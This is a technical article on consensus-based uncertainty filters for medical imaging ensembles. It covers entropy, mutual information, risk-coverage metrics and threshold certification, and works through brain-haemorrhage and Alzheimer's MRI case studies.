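Entropy, measured here in nats because the logarithms are natural, is 0 when *q* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69, when *q* is 0.5. The entropy rule excludes a scan if H(*p̄*) is too high. With two answers, this is equivalent to the mean-probability rule, because H(*p̄*) falls steadily as *p̄* moves away from 0.5. A consensus score of 0.9 corresponds to an entropy of 0.325 nats.

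With three or more possible answers, ranking scans by the entropy of their average probabilities can give a different order from ranking them by their highest average probability. Average probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95 nats. The entropy rule would refuse the second scan first, although its leading answer has a higher probability.

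### Separating doubt from disagreement

An average near 0.5 can mean that every member is unsure or that confident members contradict each other. Ten members at 0.5 have the same average as five at 0.99 and five at 0.01, and therefore the same entropy of the mean (0.69 nats), but mutual information distinguishes the two cases.

Imagine picking one member at random and drawing an answer according to its probabilities. If you don't know which member was picked, the chance of "disease" is *p̄* and your uncertainty is H(*p̄*). If you do know, your uncertainty is that member's own entropy, H(*p*ₘ). Mutual information, I, is the average reduction in uncertainty from knowing the member:

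I = H(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σ H(*p*ₘ)

Moving the last term to the other side gives the decomposition of total uncertainty:

H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ H(*p*ₘ) + I

Total uncertainty is thus the members' average doubt plus their disagreement. To see why I measures disagreement, write out the entropies. Because the *p*ₘ average to *p̄*, the terms combine into

I = (1/*M*) Σ [*p*ₘ ln(*p*ₘ/*p̄*) + (1 − *p*ₘ) ln((1 − *p*ₘ)/(1 − *p̄*))]

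Each bracket is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is 0 when the member's probabilities equal the average and positive otherwise, so mutual information is 0 only if all members give the same probabilities.

If ten members all predict 0.5, the total entropy is 0.69 nats and each member's own entropy is also 0.69, so the mutual information is 0. If five predict 0.99 and five predict 0.01, the total is again 0.69, but each member's entropy is only 0.06, so the mutual information, which measures disagreement, is 0.64 nats.

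Variance between members is a simpler measure of disagreement:

V = (1/*M*) Σ (*p*ₘ − *p̄*)²

It belongs to a similar decomposition, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) applies separately to each possible answer:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ *p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ) + V

The total variance of an ensemble's yes-or-no prediction is the average uncertainty within each network plus the variance between the networks' probabilities. If all ten networks give a probability of 0.5, the total is 0.25, all of it from uncertainty within the networks. If five give 0.99 and five give 0.01, the total is still 0.25, but about 0.24 of it comes from disagreement between them. A filter that uses either the variance between networks or mutual information refuses scans whose value is too high.

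| Ten outputs | Consensus score | Variance | Entropy of the mean (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Ten at 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Nine at 1.0, one at 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Six at 0.95, four at 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Ten at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Five at 0.99, five at 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

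Variance and mutual information do not always rank scans in the same order. The six-to-four split has 1.5 times the variance of the nine-to-one split, but almost the same mutual information. Mutual information gives more weight to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Wimmer and colleagues criticise this weighting, arguing that moving a set of probabilities up or down without changing its spread should not change the measure. For example, five members at 0.3 and five at 0.7 have the same variance, 0.04, as five at 0.55 and five at 0.95, but mutual information rises from 0.08 nats in the first case to 0.12 in the second.

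A more serious objection in the same paper is that mutual information measures conflict among members rather than the ensemble's ignorance. Suppose ten members give 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on to 0.95. Their answers cover almost the whole range, which suggests that the ensemble knows very little about the scan, but mutual information is only 0.19 nats. If nine members give 1.0 and one gives 0.0, it is 0.33 nats. A filter with a threshold of 0.25 would therefore accept the first scan and reject the second, even though nine of ten members are certain of the same answer on the second.

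Overconfidence also distorts mutual information. If five members give 0.6 and five give 0.4, mutual information is 0.02 nats. If the same members are overconfident and give 0.9 and 0.1, it rises to 0.37, although each member still favours the same answer. Correcting the members' probabilities first can reduce this distortion. Sadib and colleagues adjusted each thyroid network's logits before computing mutual information, although their stated reason is that their biopsy suggestions depend on probability thresholds. They multiplied each logit by one number and added another, choosing both numbers so that the probabilities best fitted the diagnoses of 200 images set aside for the purpose.

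*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes alternatives that compare members in pairs. One averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs. This average has no upper limit, and it is infinite for nine members at 1.0 and one at 0.0, because one member gives zero probability to the answer that the others give a probability of 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each member of a pair with the pair's average, so no pair can contribute more than 0.69 nats. The nine-to-one split then scores 0.12. The survey does not claim that this version detects unfamiliar images best, and recommends testing the measures on the ensemble and the kind of change in question. Filters for outlines also compare members in pairs, using the Dice score.

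Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each answer. This range measures how far apart the members are, but a single outlier can make it wide. If nine members give an answer a probability of 1.0 and one gives it 0.0, the range is 0 to 1. If five give it 0.99 and five give it 0.01, the range is slightly narrower, at 0.01 to 0.99.

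### Ambiguous scans, split answers and shared errors

The table below applies the rules to five sets of outputs. The limits for variance (0.05) and mutual information (0.1 nats) are illustrative.

| Rule | Ten at 0.99 | Ten at 0.85 | Nine at 1.0, one at 0.0 | Ten at 0.51 | Five at 0.99, five at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse (tie) |
| Unanimity | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
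| Nine of ten votes | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Mean of at least 0.9 | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Entropy of the mean up to 0.33 | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Variance up to 0.05 | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Mutual information up to 0.1 | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

Ten members might all output 0.51 for an ambiguous but familiar scan, such as one with faint signs that turned out to be disease in about half of the similar training scans. Each member has learned that frequency, so their outputs agree. The mean and entropy rules refuse this scan because the outputs are close to 0.5. The variance and mutual information rules accept it because the outputs are close to each other, and the system then reports an answer that is little better than chance. Vote counting may accept or refuse it, depending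 on which side of 0.5 each member's output falls.

Wimmer and colleagues reduced images of handwritten digits to a tenth of their resolution, about 3 by 3 pixels, and accuracy fell sharply. The average entropy of the ensemble's members rose, but mutual information stayed very low. A filter based on mutual information alone would have accepted many of these unreadable images.

The thyroid system avoids this problem because its second rule, which uses the average probability, catches the ambiguous images that mutual information misses. Sadib and colleagues found that variance and the highest average probability both ranked errors better than mutual information did.

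In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) used the entropy of the mean prediction to decide which retinal photographs to send to a specialist. They reasoned that uncertainty within individual networks and disagreement between them can both lead to a wrong diagnosis, so a filter meant to catch errors should respond to both. But the hospital cannot tell from entropy alone why the system refused a scan. Recording mutual information as well would show whether the networks were individually uncertain or disagreed with each other, and would take almost no extra computation.

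When members split evenly and confidently on an unfamiliar scan, every rule in the table rejects it, including majority vote if the result is a tie. If nine of ten members confidently give the same wrong answer, the mean rule at 0.9 can accept the scan, while the unanimity, variance and mutual information rules can reject it because one member disagrees. These stricter rules also reject familiar scans on which a single member is wrong.

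Networks in an ensemble do not always disagree about an unfamiliar scan. Wimmer and colleagues trained an ensemble to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed it irregular polygons. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, rose, but so did average entropy, which measures the uncertainty in each member's own prediction. A rule based only on disagreement would ignore this second kind of uncertainty.

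If all ten members give 0.99 on an unfamiliar scan, every rule accepts it. The rules use only the members' probabilities, so they cannot distinguish this scan from a clear, familiar one that produces the same ten numbers. To catch the unfamiliar scan, engineers need members that respond differently to it or a check that uses other information. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists several such checks, including one that measures the distance between an image's internal features (the numbers a network computes before its final answer) and those of the training images.

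## Choosing the threshold and counting the cost of refusals

Most of the rules above compare a score with a threshold that someone has to choose. To see the effect of each choice, researchers run the filter on scans with known answers and record the coverage and error rate at every possible threshold.

### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose there are *N* such scans. Scan *i* has a consensus score *s*ᵢ, and its loss *ℓ*ᵢ is 1 if the ensemble's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. At a threshold *t*, the system accepts every scan with *s*ᵢ ≥ *t*, so

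coverage = (number of accepted scans) / *N*

selective risk = (sum of *ℓ*ᵢ over the accepted scans) / (number of accepted scans)

With this loss, selective risk is the error rate on accepted scans, or 1 minus retained accuracy. The same formula works with other losses. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends allowing them because accuracy is often a poor measure when one diagnosis is rare or when the network labels individual pixels. For outlines, *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) uses 1 minus a quality measure such as the Dice score as the loss, which avoids having to choose the score at which an outline becomes a failure.

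The table ranks ten invented scans from the highest consensus score to the lowest. Each row gives the result of accepting that scan and all those above it.

| Rank | Consensus score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Silent failures as a share of all ten scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | Right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | Right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
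| 4 | 0.95 | Right | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.93 | Right | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.91 | Wrong | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.86 | Right | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.78 | Right | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.66 | Wrong | 90% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 30.0% | 30% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Risk is zero up to 50% coverage and 30% at full coverage, which is the ensemble's error rate without a filter. In between, risk sometimes falls as coverage grows. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 increases the number of accepted scans from six to eight but reduces the error rate from 16.7% to 12.5%, because the ensemble is right about both extra scans. With thousands of scans the curve is smoother.

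The area under the curve, AURC, summarises all the thresholds in one number. If *R*ₖ is the error rate among the *k* highest-scoring scans,

AURC = (1/*N*) × (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_N)

For the ten scans, the AURC is (0.167 + 0.143 + 0.125 + 0.222 + 0.300)/10, or about 0.096. If the scores carried no information, the expected error rate would be 30% at every coverage, so the expected AURC would be 0.30. Even a perfect ranking, with the three errors in the last three places, would give 0.065. AURC therefore depends on the ensemble's accuracy as well as its ranking, and comparing two AURCs makes sense only if they come from the same test scans.

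Two systems with similar accuracy can have very different risk-coverage curves. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained two small networks to classify 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal, then compared the better network with the average of both. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but averaging reduced the AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022. The single network made no errors on its most confident 18.3% of predictions, and the pair made none on its most confident 72.8%.

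The pair also missed more abnormal cells than the single network (14 versus 10), and its probabilities matched the frequency of right answers less closely. AURC does not measure this mismatch because it depends only on the order of the scores. A hospital that wants a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of being right needs to check that separately.

### Why AURC can favour the worse system

In AURC, one error near the top of the ranking can outweigh several further down. An error at rank 1 counts in every *R*ₖ and makes *R*₁ equal to 100%. With ten scans, it adds 0.293 to the AURC, while an error at rank 6 adds 0.065 and one at rank 10 adds 0.010.

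Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed dividing the number of accepted errors by all *N* scans instead of by the accepted scans only. They call this share the generalised risk. It is the last column of the table above, and it equals coverage times selective risk. The area under its curve is the AUGRC, which is the rate of silent failures averaged over all coverages. It lies between 0 and 0.5, and lower is better. For right-or-wrong answers, it depends only on the accuracy *a* and on the probability *q* that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

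AUGRC = (1 − *q*) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½ × (1 − *a*)²

Improving either *a* or *q* always lowers the AUGRC but does not always lower the AURC, as two invented systems with ten scans each show.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong answers | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Accuracy, *a* | 70% | 60% |
| Ranking quality, *q* | 67% | 50% |
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| AUGRC | 0.115 | 0.200 |

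System B makes more errors, and its scores separate correct from incorrect predictions no better than chance, yet it has the better (lower) AURC. System A correctly gets the better AUGRC. In a ranking of ten, moving an error up one place adds 0.01 to the AUGRC, wherever in the ranking the move occurs.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on a standard collection of small everyday photographs. One method had the better accuracy and the better ranking but the worse AURC, largely because of four confident errors out of 446, all on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

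An error at rank 1 is still serious, because any threshold that accepts some scans will accept that one. A hospital that plans to accept only a small group of scans with very confident predictions should check the selective risk for that group. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for judging a chosen threshold and AUGRC for comparing methods before setting a threshold.

### Fixing the workload, the error rate or the cost

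*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to state the aim. The hospital can fix a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate, or fix a maximum error rate and maximize coverage.

Fixing coverage suits a hospital that knows how many scans its radiologists can read. If they can read 20% of the scans, engineers set the threshold so that the lowest-scoring 20% fall below it. Engineers need only the scores to do this, so they can use scans without known diagnoses. In the example, the threshold would lie between 0.66 and 0.78, and 12.5% of the accepted answers would be wrong, an error rate that this method does not control.

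Engineers can instead set a limit on the error rate, which requires scans with known answers. They then find the highest coverage that keeps the error rate within the limit. The system in the example could accept eight scans with a limit of 15%, but only five with a limit of 10%.

An older approach assigns a cost to each outcome. Let a radiologist's review cost 1 unit and a silent failure cost *C* units. The total is then

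cost = (number of refused scans) + *C* × (number of accepted errors)

Accepting five of the ten scans costs 5 units, accepting eight costs 2 + *C*, and accepting all ten costs 3*C*. If a silent failure is as costly as one to three reviews, accepting eight scans has the lowest total cost. If it is costlier than three reviews, accepting five does. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, preferred to fix the error rate because meaningful costs are often hard to state. But a hospital that chooses a threshold still implicitly decides how many reviews avoiding an error is worth.

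Researchers also set the threshold at a round number, such as the arbitrary 0.9 in the Alzheimer's system, or base it on how much human readers differ.

### Why the final test needs different scans

Whichever aim it chooses, the hospital should set the threshold on one set of scans and report results from another. A threshold chosen for its low error rate on one set partly reflects luck in that set. In the example, a threshold of 0.92 gives five accepted scans and no errors. If the scores ranked the scans at random, the top five would still be free of errors in 1 of every 12 orderings. An engineer who tried many scores and thresholds would probably find such a result by chance.

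The Pap smear study reached 72.8% coverage without errors, but finding the point just before the first error requires knowing the test answers. Albzour and Lam kept separate images for adjusting the probabilities, which does not remove this problem. The figure describes the ranking on those 917 images and does not provide a threshold that a laboratory could have chosen in advance with the same result.

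Sadib and colleagues were more careful with their thyroid system. In each of five rounds, they set aside 1,000 images for the final test and split the other 4,000 into separate groups for training the networks, deciding when to stop training, adjusting the probabilities and choosing the thresholds.

Geifman and El-Yaniv chose thresholds on about 5,000 everyday photographs and tested them on about 5,000 others. At five of six thresholds, the error rate was higher on the new photographs. The largest difference was 0.4 percentage points (5.3% versus 5.7%). With a few dozen scans instead of 5,000 photographs, the differences could be far larger.

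### How many accepted scans a guarantee needs

A low error rate on a small set proves little about future scans. To say how much it proves, Geifman and El-Yaniv compute an upper bound *b* on the true error rate. Suppose the system accepts *m* scans from the calibration set, meaning the labelled scans used to choose the threshold, and *k* of those answers are wrong. The bound is the value of *b* that solves

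Σ C(*m*, *j*) × *b*^*j* × (1 − *b*)^(*m* − *j*) = δ, summed over *j* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* scans from *m*. The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true error rate is *b*. With δ = 0.05, a true error rate above *b* would produce *k* or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)^*m* = 0.05. For *m* = 60 accepted scans, *b* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. A filter that made no mistakes on 60 accepted scans could therefore be wrong on about one in 20 of the scans it accepts in future.

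| Errors among accepted scans | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 45% |
| 0 of 60 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 of 60 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 of 60 | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| 0 of 299 | 0% | 1.0% |

Only accepted scans count towards *m*. With 30% coverage, a hospital would need about 1,000 labelled scans to obtain 299 accepted ones, and a single error among those 299 would rule out a 1% guarantee.

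These bounds apply to one threshold chosen in advance. If engineers try several and keep the best, they must allow for the chance that one of them only looked good. Geifman and El-Yaniv do this with a search procedure:

1. Rank the calibration scans by score and place a threshold in the middle.
2. Calculate the bound, using δ divided by the number of thresholds the search will try.
3. If the bound is below the target error rate, lower the threshold to accept more scans. Otherwise, raise it.
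4. Halve the remaining range and repeat.

The search tries only about log₂ *m* thresholds, or 13 for 5,000 images, so the correction is small. With a target error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, the filter accepted 78.6% of the new photographs and was wrong on 0.92% of those it accepted.

Comparing more candidate settings increases the number of images needed for a guarantee. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five scores for a single network on the same kind of photographs, with 21 thresholds for each score and three sizes of calibration set. Keeping an overall confidence of 95% across all 315 combinations required a δ of about 0.00016 for each bound. At that level, proving an error rate below 5% takes at least 171 accepted images without an error, compared with 59 for a single threshold.

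The system accepted more images when it was calibrated on a larger set. With entropy as the score and a target error rate of 5% among accepted answers, it accepted 70.8% of the test images after calibration on 250 images, 80.6% after 500 and 84.8% after 1,000. At the largest size, 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong, far enough below the target to show that the bound was conservative. A shortage of labels reduced acceptance most for scores that ranked errors less well. With 250 images, Gogulapati could not certify any threshold for a score based on the distance between internal features, so under the study's rules that system refused every image.

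### When new scans differ from the calibration scans

These guarantees require the calibration scans and future scans to be independent draws from the same population, though some methods need only a slightly weaker condition. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025), which uses one threshold to accept a case and another to decide how many possible answers to list for it, assumes that the calibration data are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information.

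A new scanner breaks both assumptions. The bound might correctly limit errors to 5% of accepted answers on the old scanner but be useless on the new one. The calculation uses only the old scans, so it would not reveal this. Sadib and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed when they moved to a second thyroid collection, and the share of images sent to radiologists more than doubled.

If engineers know how patients at a new hospital differ from those in the calibration set, they can sometimes correct for the difference by weighting the calibration scans. If patients over 80 are twice as common at the new hospital, each calibration scan from such a patient counts double. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends its analysis to such weights but notes that large weights make the estimate depend on a few scans, so the calibration set may need to be larger, and that capping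 the weights generally introduces bias. The paper leaves to future work a full guarantee for a threshold chosen with estimated weights. Weighting also cannot help if the calibration set contains nothing like the new scans, for example because they come from a type of scanner that the developers never used.

The direct remedy is to label scans from the new hospital, but those labels can either improve the confidence score or certify its threshold. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about medical images, examines how to divide a fixed number of local labels between the two uses. A better score ranks errors lower, but each label used to improve it is unavailable for certifying the threshold.

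Even a valid guarantee applies only to the average over accepted scans. The error rate can still differ between patient groups, and between positive and negative answers.

### Five networks checking a brain-haemorrhage detector

The Ensembled Monitoring Model, a head CT system by Fang and colleagues, illustrates these choices in a hospital setting. Its five networks check a commercial detector that has US Food and Drug Administration clearance and reports only whether a scan shows bleeding and which slices look suspicious. The researchers trained the networks on 18,370 studies from a public competition and tested them on 2,919 from Stanford. Radiologists still read every scan. According to Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, they see a green, yellow or red confidence level next to the detector's answer.

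The paper labels the following counts only as positive or negative for haemorrhage. They match the collection's totals of 1,315 studies with a bleed and 1,604 without only if the labels refer to the detector's output.

| Detector's answer | All five agree, right | All five agree, wrong | Fewer agree, right | Fewer agree, wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 632 | 21 | 151 | 39 | 843 |
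| No bleed | 847 | 117 | 697 | 415 | 2,076 |
| Both | 1,479 | 138 | 848 | 454 | 2,919 |

Overall, 2,327 of 2,919 answers (79.7%) were correct, compared with 1,479 of 1,617 (91.5%) when all five networks agreed. Of the 138 errors made with full agreement, 117 were missed bleeds, more than a fifth of the 532 bleeds the detector missed altogether. With full agreement, a report of a bleed was right 97% of the time and a report of no bleed 88%. A single threshold on agreement would therefore give very different error rates for the two answers.

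The rule of Fang and colleagues avoids a single threshold. In full, it has three levels of confidence:

| Networks that agree with the detector | Confidence in "bleed" | Confidence in "no bleed" |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Increased | Increased |
| Three or four | Similar | Similar |
| One or two | Decreased | Similar |
| None | Decreased | Decreased |

Expert radiologists helped set these limits after seeing the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. The paper describes only one test collection, so the reported gains appear to come from the same studies used to set the limits. This could overstate the gains somewhat, although six possible levels of agreement left less room for overfitting than a continuous score would have.

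To estimate the benefit, the researchers assumed that a radiologist would re-examine every answer flagged for decreased confidence and always reach the right diagnosis. They counted a flag as a false alarm if the detector had been right. Because 45% of the test studies showed a bleed, far more than in most clinics, they also resampled the studies to imitate prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%, which are close to the levels in different parts of their own hospital.

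The paper gives the gain as a relative increase in the accuracy of each kind of answer, and apparently gives the false alarms as a share of all studies. These percentages are hard to compare, so the last two columns convert them into approximate counts. At 5% prevalence, for example, the detector correctly reports about 30 bleeds per 1,000 studies, so a relative gain of 38% means about 11 corrected errors.

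| Detector's answer | Prevalence | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms | Errors corrected per 1,000 studies | False alarms per 1,000 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

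Fang and colleagues conclude that the flags are worthwhile for reported bleeds at every prevalence, but for negative answers only at 30%. The counts support checking reported bleeds when bleeds are rare, because at 5% prevalence more than half of the detector's positive answers are wrong, so a flag usually points to a real error. At 30%, however, the flags on positive answers produce about one false alarm for each correction, which is hard to see from the percentages of 4.7% and 0.89%.

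For negative answers at 5% prevalence, radiologists would re-examine about 18 studies to find 4 missed bleeds. The researchers consider this an unfavourable balance, but a hospital that considers finding a missed bleed worth more than five extra readings could reasonably disagree. The researchers also tried flagging negative answers when up to two networks agreed with the detector, and this increased unnecessary reviews.

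Prevalence also affects the errors that pass with full agreement. If the networks and the detector behaved the same way on a group with 5% bleeds, coverage at full agreement would still be about 54%, and retained accuracy would rise to about 97%. But the detector alone would already be right on 94% of scans, so the gain from filtering would shrink from 12 percentage points to between 2 and 3. A single retained accuracy figure from a collection with high disease prevalence is therefore a poor guide to the benefit in an outpatient clinic.

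Fang and colleagues also varied the number of networks in the ensemble and the amount of training data, and measured how well the ensemble identified the detector's errors across all levels of agreement. A fifth network added little for the commercial detector, but for a second, open-source detector, performance kept improving up to five networks, the most they tried. More training data generally helped, but the improvement levelled off at around 10,000 studies. According to Carey's account of the later journal version, performance was near-optimal with 4,592 studies, a quarter of the full set.

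The effect of training data depended on the size of the networks. Large networks trained on all the data generally performed best, and large networks trained on only 918 studies performed worst. At 5% prevalence, though, small networks trained on 918 studies performed best. The researchers suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to the training collection, where 41% of the studies showed a bleed. If so, the prevalence of bleeds at the hospital matters for designing the ensemble as well as for setting its threshold.

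A further analysis of 281 studies looked at which features predicted full agreement. For scans with a bleed, blood volume mattered most, and larger bleeds produced more agreement. For scans without one, the strongest predictors were brain volume, the patient's age and head rotation, and features that resembled blood reduced agreement. Very faint bleeds were a common source of the unanimous errors, and they are also the cases where it is least safe to assume that a radiologist's second look will be perfect. The paper warns that full agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

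All of these results come from past scans. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief from May 2026, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues still rely on the original collection of nearly 3,000 studies and describe no prospective test in which radiologists used the system during their work. They report that performance differed by gender, age and racial group, probably because the training data under-represented some patients or differed from the test population. They also say that each new clinical use currently needs its own labelled training set.

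## How much accuracy exclusion gained in Alzheimer's MRI

Fang and colleagues tested their haemorrhage monitor on scans from one hospital. The Alzheimer's study by Leming and colleagues, published in March 2023, is an early test of a consensus filter across several hospitals, and it gives accuracy and coverage for each group of scans. In people over 55, with the two diagnostic groups matched for age, the filter raised accuracy from 57.9% to 79.2% but excluded 3,242 of 3,948 scans.

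### The scans and their labels

The researchers trained the ten networks on 17,076 brain MRIs that Massachusetts General Hospital collected between 1995 and 2018. They then tested the networks on five other sets: later scans from the same hospital (2019 to 2021), older and newer scans from Brigham and Women's Hospital, and older and newer scans that patients brought from outside hospitals.

The researchers counted a patient as having Alzheimer's if the records showed a prescription for galantamine, rivastigmine, donepezil or memantine, or a certain diagnosis code, and nobody reviewed these diagnoses for the study. They removed patients with brain tumours, strokes or head injuries, so the study can't show whether the filter would refuse a scan with a tumour. Such scans are common in practice. *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* (Leming and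 Im, 2025), a follow-up with data from the same hospitals, excluded about a quarter of the Massachusetts General patients for head injuries or malignant tumours.

Alzheimer's patients are much older on average than other people who have brain scans, so a network could score well by estimating age. The researchers therefore drew an age-matched sample from each test set, limited to people over 55 and with about as many Alzheimer's patients as others. Guessing would be right about half the time on such a sample.

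### Training against eleven confounders

In this study, a confounder is a property of the patient or the scan, such as the scanner used, that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A 2022 preprint by Leming and colleagues lists the training scans by MRI site. At one site, 196 of 294 scans (67%) came from patients labelled as having Alzheimer's, compared with 958 of 6,426 (15%) at another. A network that could recognise the site could use it as a shortcut for predicting the diagnosis.

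The researchers chose eleven confounders from 141 recorded variables. Seven describe the patient: age, sex, ethnic group, religion, marital status, employment, and whether the patient was staying in hospital. Four describe the scan: its radio frequency, the rate at which the body absorbs radio energy, a timing setting called repetition time, and a signal setting called pixel bandwidth. They included religion, which a brain scan is unlikely to reveal, as a comparison.

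Each network has two parts. An encoder reduces the scan to 1,024 numbers, or features, and a regressor uses those features to predict the diagnosis and the confounders. Training goes as follows:

1. Select a batch of scans. In one half, Alzheimer's and non-Alzheimer's scans are equally common. In the other half, the values of one confounder are equally common, and each new batch uses a different confounder.
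2. Keep the regressor fixed and adjust the encoder. The target is the correct diagnosis, together with one constant answer for each confounder, whatever its true value. Every patient should appear to have the same age and the same sex, for instance.
3. Adjust the regressor to predict the correct diagnosis and the true confounders from the encoder's features.
4. Repeat with new batches, until the network has trained on 33,000 scans, counting repeats.

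The method is called adversarial because steps 2 and 3 work against each other. The regressor gets better at finding traces of age or scanner in the features, and the encoder gets better at removing them. The researchers gave the diagnosis six times the weight of a confounder so that the networks would still learn it.

After training, the regressor predicted every confounder with an AUROC within about 0.1 of 0.5, which is close to guessing. This is good evidence that the encoder removed the confounder information this regressor could use, but a new network trained on the same features might still recover some.

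For comparison, the researchers trained two more ensembles with the same structure, on the same scans in the same order. The baseline ensemble learned to predict only the diagnosis. The "confounded" ensemble learned to predict the diagnosis and the true values of all eleven confounders.

### Accuracy before and after exclusion

The filter used the mean-probability rule with a threshold of 0.9. The table shows results for the adversarially trained ensemble on the age-matched samples. The 95% intervals and the last column were calculated from the published accuracies and counts.

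| Test set | Scans | Accuracy, all scans | Accepted (coverage) | Accuracy, accepted scans (95% interval) | Accuracy, refused scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General, 2019–2021 | 276 | 64.9% | 117 (42%) | 84.6% (77–90%) | 50% |
| Brigham and Women's, before 2019 | 2,923 | 57.0% | 471 (16%) | 75.4% (71–79%) | 53% |
| Brigham and Women's, 2019 onwards | 293 | 55.3% | 31 (11%) | 90.3% (75–97%) | 51% |
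| Outside hospitals, before 2019 | 315 | 60.3% | 66 (21%) | 90.9% (82–96%) | 52% |
| Outside hospitals, 2019 onwards | 141 | 63.1% | 21 (15%) | 81.0% (60–92%) | 60% |
| All five | 3,948 | 57.9% | 706 (18%) | 79.2% (76–82%) | 53% |

In the last row, the ensemble was right on 57.9% of all 3,948 scans, or about 2,286, and on 79.2% of the 706 accepted scans, or about 559. That leaves about 1,727 correct answers among the 3,242 refused scans, an accuracy of 53.3%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a hospital would lose little by withholding these answers.

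The result therefore depends as much on the networks as on the filter. The networks could hardly tell Alzheimer's patients from other people on more than four-fifths of the age-matched scans. The filter picked out a minority on which they could, but 147 of the 706 accepted answers, about one in five, were silent failures, meaning they were wrong but not excluded.

The older Brigham scans had the lowest accuracy after filtering, 75.4%, and they make up 74% of the age-matched scans and two-thirds of the accepted ones. The paper's abstract omits this result and reports only the filtered accuracies from the three newer sets, which were 84.6%, 90.3% and 81.0%. The results section also states that accuracy stays above 80% in different settings, which is not true of the older Brigham scans. Filtering raised the combined accuracy on the other four sets from 60.5% to 86.8% and kept 235 of their 1,025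 scans.

Leming and colleagues suggest that the older records were poorly organised, so some scans were mislabelled, and that the older images were worse. They add that doctors would have looked more carefully at scans worth importing from elsewhere, which might explain why the older outside scans did better. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

The totals differ between the preprint and the journal version of the paper. In the preprint, pooled accuracy rises from 58.1% to 75.3%, with 857 of 4,776 scans kept. But the preprint's five separate results for this ensemble match the journal's and add up to the journal's totals.

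### Separating the filter from the training method

For the newer scans from Massachusetts General, the abstract reports an accuracy of 84.6% "with MUCRAN", an adversarial training method, and 72.5% without it. Both figures are for the scans that remained after filtering, so the 12-point difference is between training methods. Filtering raised the accuracy of the MUCRAN-trained ensemble from 64.9% on all the scans to 84.6% on those that remained.

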